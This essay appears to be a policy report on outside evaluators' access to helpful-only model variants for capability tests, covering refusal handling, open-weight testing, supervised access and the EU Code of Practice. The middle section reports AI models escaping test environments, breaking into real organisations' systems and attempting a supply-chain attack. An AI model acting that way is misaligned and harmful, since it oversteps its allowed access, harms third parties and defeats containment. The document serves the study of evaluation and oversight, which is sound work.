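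The evaluator also can't apply its own elicitation to a model that complies. Suppose the variant completes 50 of 100 tasks with the developer's tools and would complete 60 with an evaluator's better tools. If the released model refuses 40 percent of the tasks, it completes about 36 with the evaluator's tools. Nobody measures the 60, because only the developer has the variant and it doesn't have the evaluator's tools. The evaluator could recover the 60 by excluding refusals from the score, but only if the model refuses easy and hard tasks at the same rate. How much this matters depends on whether outsiders have better tools. They probably do for some specialised tests, but for many others the developer will have tried harder.

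An evaluator who can query the variant avoids both problems but has no control over its training. The evaluator can count refusals, test the variant for sandbagging, and compare it with the released model on harmless tasks, but can't train a better variant if these checks reveal a fault. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* had a similar limit because it studied Anthropic's variants without information about how the company had trained them.

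Fine-tuning access would help a great deal, because an evaluator could train the refusals out of the finished model and see whether its own version outscored the developer's helpful-only variant. Charnock and colleagues list unfiltered fine-tuning as a grey-box method. None of the four developers whose deepest level of access is known from the 2025 record reported offering it.

Differences in access also make it hard to compare developers' models. Suppose one company gives evaluators a helpful-only variant that refuses 5 percent of tasks, and another gives them its released model, which refuses 40 percent. If the first model can solve 60 percent of the tasks and the second 70 percent, they will score about 57 and 42 percent, and the evaluator would rank the weaker model first. Excluding refused tasks from the scores or reporting bounds would reveal the problem but wouldn't settle the ranking.

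Finally, an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill can lose access to a model altogether. AISI could have tested Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, after its release. But Fable falls back to older models on the tasks AISI would care most about, so AISI would have been scoring Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 there.

### Models with public weights

Evaluators don't need a developer's permission to modify an open-weight model. But the British and American institutes seem to have done little of this in their recent cyber tests, mainly because the models rarely refused.

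For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, but it had little reason to do so because safeguards barely interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code), and AISI got past this by retrying a few times.

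Retrying is the least invasive way to get past refusals, because it leaves the weights unchanged and so can't damage the model. It works when refusals vary between attempts. If a model randomly refuses a task 30 percent of the time, the chance that it refuses five times in a row is about 0.2 percent. But when a model always refuses the task, the evaluator has to edit the model, fine-tune it or rely on bounds.

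Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a less clear case. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They couldn't yet modify the model, so they tested it as Moonshot had built it. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, and does not mention any change to the weights. The way the model was hosted also limited the institutes to some of their cyber tests.

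| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score (41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to the point of running any code on the target | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished the network attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the institutes gave the model initial access.

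The institutes tested the American closed models with "system-level safeguards" disabled to reduce refusals, which probably means that the classifiers were off but the trained refusals remained. Any remaining refusals would have lowered the closed models' scores, so the measured gap may be too small. The institutes also made no special effort to get the best out of Kimi K3, which could have made the gap too large. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for this reason. Both effects are hard to estimate from only ten attempts at the network and a single exploit benchmark, but elicitation alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 0 to 20.

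TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. AISI had planned to test Kimi K3 again once the weights were out, but its blog had listed no results from a second test by late October.

Access to a model's weights matters more when refusals or missing knowledge lower its score. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered hazardous data out of the training material. It found that the filtering was effective but might not withstand fine-tuning. An evaluator could hardly discover that weakness by prompting a model on the developer's servers.

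Open-weight models also trail closed ones. AISI put the gap in cyber ability at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. An evaluator that insists on holding the weights will therefore study abilities that the leading closed models had several months earlier. It can still learn how much refusal removal and extra training usually add to a score, though a closed model with stronger harmlessness training may respond differently.

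### Why developers hold the variant back

Developers worry that someone will steal or misuse the variant, and after recent incidents they also worry that a model under test will attack real systems.

Theft is a strong reason not to hand over weights but a weaker reason to refuse an evaluator query access, since the weights can stay on the developer's servers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) give a more detailed account of the risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google and after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Their access–risk matrix covers only closed models. It gives an indicative severity for each of seven kinds of risk at each type of evaluator access, from simple queries to access to the developer's computing infrastructure.

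The seven risks are:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities, for example by training a copy;
- manipulation of the model;
- jailbreaks and other ways past its safety measures;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen login details;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

They treat use of the model as a weapon as a possible result of any of these.

A helpful-only variant isn't one of the access types in this scheme, which describe how deeply an evaluator can read or change the model. Querying the variant is shallow access by that measure, so theft and manipulation are no more likely than with the released model. But a stolen password is far more serious, because the thief gets a model that doesn't refuse requests and needs no jailbreak. A forgotten account poses a similar danger. Ordinary remedies for both include accounts that expire and strict limits on who can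 log in.

The evaluator's own staff are another risk. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator using a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack. They consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think developers can probably manage the risks of wider access with safeguards that other industries already use. That seems right for a few well-vetted organisations but less clear for a large and growing field of small ones.

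In summer 2026, developers gained a more concrete reason for caution. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during cyber tests and broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. In the partner's environment, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The models were running without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, as is standard in such tests.

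AISI also had an incident from 25 to 28 July, during tests in which it deliberately allowed internet access. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the institute's technical paper, which records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge with a supply-chain attack. It created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of a real open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

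These incidents support some caution about outside testing. After the fourth case came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including those of its own red team, and found nothing else of similar severity. So the company's worst cases all came from one outside partner's environment. But an earlier, smaller search had missed the fourth case, and one partner's mistake is weak evidence about evaluators in general. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

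None of the accounts describes a helpful-only variant. In AISI's case the developer's classifiers were off, and Anthropic's description of its own four cases suggests the same. A helpful-only variant might well be worse, since training against refusal has made some models more broadly misaligned. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* sets out two dangers that the company's safeguards must cover for a model at its Critical cyber level, both in development and before release: people misusing the model, and the model taking unauthorised action itself. Lending a variant to an evaluator raises both dangers.

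Developers and evaluators have since tightened their tests. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI is restricting internet access, adding real-time monitoring that can stop an agent mid-task, and redesigning its tests so that containment doesn't depend on the model's restraint. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), published in November, gives recommendations on test design. The post is mainly about whether models behave safely, not about their capabilities, but it also covers tests run with safeguards disabled. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (2026), Anthropic cautioned that models with safeguards disabled may probe beyond the test environment. Anthropic has temporarily stopped running many of its tests with internet access, and it monitors web-search tests in real time.

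Testing in a sealed environment makes results somewhat less accurate. A browser accounted for much of the improvement in OpenAI's worst-case biology tests of gpt-oss, so a model tested without one may score lower than it would for an attacker who has one. A sealed environment is still the sensible default for a variant that never refuses, and evaluators can supply saved copies of web pages for the tasks that need them.

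### Supervised access and testing by proxy

The most direct remedy is to let evaluators use the variant under supervision, either over a controlled connection or on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues borrow most of the details from audits in other industries. Each tester gets an account that expires automatically and has only the access the work requires, and the developer logs every action. Testers view the most sensitive material in a reading room, with an escort. One member of the developer's staff handles the arrangements, which saves both sides time.

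Evaluators working on the developer's premises could help make the variant, which is hard to do remotely. They could ask for a second version with different anti-refusal training, or run the fine-tuning themselves without the weights leaving the developer. This would take time from the developer's staff who are busiest just before a release, and Charnock and colleagues note that many developers may lack people with the right experience.

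Supervision also conflicts with the evaluator's need for secrecy. A private test is useful only while the developer hasn't seen it, because a developer could train on the questions, even by accident. For this reason, Google, xAI and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that they neither log nor keep evaluators' prompts and answers, and OpenAI offers the same on request where technically feasible. But Anthropic found its four incidents by searching transcripts. If a developer keeps no records of outside tests on a helpful-only variant, the evaluator has to do the monitoring, and a dishonest evaluator would not report itself. As a compromise, the evaluator could keep full logs and a third party could hold a sealed copy, to be opened if something goes wrong.

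Alternatively, the developer can run the evaluator's tasks on the variant and return the transcripts. The variant never leaves the company's control, which addresses the risk of testers stealing or misusing it. This works well for fixed sets of questions with clear answers but badly for agentic tasks, because the evaluator can't adjust the prompts and tools as it sees how the model fails. Most of the skill in elicitation is in making those adjustments. The evaluator also has to give the developer its private tasks.

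Secure enclaves might get around that last problem. These are sealed computing environments that can run the evaluator's tasks on the developer's model without the evaluator seeing the model or the developer seeing the tasks. Charnock and colleagues think that such tools must become more efficient at large scale and easier to operate before companies can rely on them. Current enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time.

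With testing by proxy, the evaluator has to trust that the developer ran the right model properly. If the set includes harmless tasks, the evaluator can check this in part by running those tasks on the released model and asking the developer to run them on both versions. Their scores for the released model should match. With 200 harmless tasks and a score near 60 percent, chance could easily produce a five-point difference, so the check would catch a careless run but not a slightly weaker setup. It also can't show that the developer tried as hard on the hazardous tasks as on the harmless ones.

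### Published details and embedded evaluators

The easiest remedy is for developers to publish more about the variant, which they can do without giving outsiders new access. Even a few figures, such as the variant's refusal rates and sandbagging results, would let outsiders rule out some explanations for a low score. Anthropic's November post recommends that testers document their configurations so that others can reproduce the results. Outsiders can't reproduce results from a private variant, but the same documentation would at least show them what the developer measured.

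Outside evaluators have to trust the details that developers report about the variant. Still, a specific claim is easier to disprove than a vague one. If a developer states that its variant refuses 1 percent of virology questions, any evaluator who later gets a few days with the variant can test that quickly.

Embedded evaluators would work inside the company for longer periods and see how it makes and tests its models. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to control the pace of development. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. For helpful-only variants, an embedded evaluator could watch the anti-refusal training, see scores the company decided not to publish, and notice if the company had tested five variants and reported the lowest score.

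That makes embedding the best way to check the ceiling, as long as the evaluator can speak freely. This is far from certain, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's October 2026 assessment. Readers may be unable to check an embedded evaluator's public judgement, but the judgement of someone independent who has seen the evidence is still worth more than the company's own. Evaluators who spend months inside one company may also grow reluctant to criticise it, and those who move between companies could carry trade secrets with them.

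Embedding evaluators also does little to help compare companies unless the same group runs the same tests at several of them. A company can end a voluntary arrangement as easily as Anthropic left AISI out of one round of testing. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that much of the testing still happens inside the companies, despite calls for independent assessment.

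### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. The Code of Practice turns this into specific commitments and addresses helpful-only variants fairly directly. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models and give those evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. Examples of adequate access include the model's activations and reasoning, and the "model version(s) with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". Signatories also promise not to store or analyse the evaluators' test data without permission.

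This goes further than anything in the developers' own policies described earlier, but it still allows developers to give evaluators less access. Access to the least restricted version is only an example of adequate access, and Hurel and colleagues describe the commitment as applying "where appropriate". The commitment also covers only versions that exist. If a developer never trained a helpful-only variant, its least restricted version might be the released model with the classifiers off, which would still have its trained refusals. A rule requiring access to a version with a negligible refusal rate, the standard OpenAI sets for its own tests, would cover that case.

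The Code also doesn't define "appropriate" access in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, matching the Code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The lowest level provides black-box access and minimal information, and might suit a minor update. The middle level provides grey-box access and might suit a large jump in capability. Since they count a helpful-only variant as a black-box method, a regulator using their scheme could ask for the variant even at the lowest level. This would be reasonable, because the variant often matters more for hazard tests than access to the model's internals.

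Two exceptions weaken the duty to use outside evaluators. A signatory is exempt if it has shown that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exception could become circular, because a developer might cite scores from a private variant to show that a new model is no more dangerous than the last, and those are the scores an outside evaluator would have checked.

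Signatories also do not have to accept any particular evaluator, so a developer could meet the Code's terms while leaving out AISI if another qualified group tested the model.
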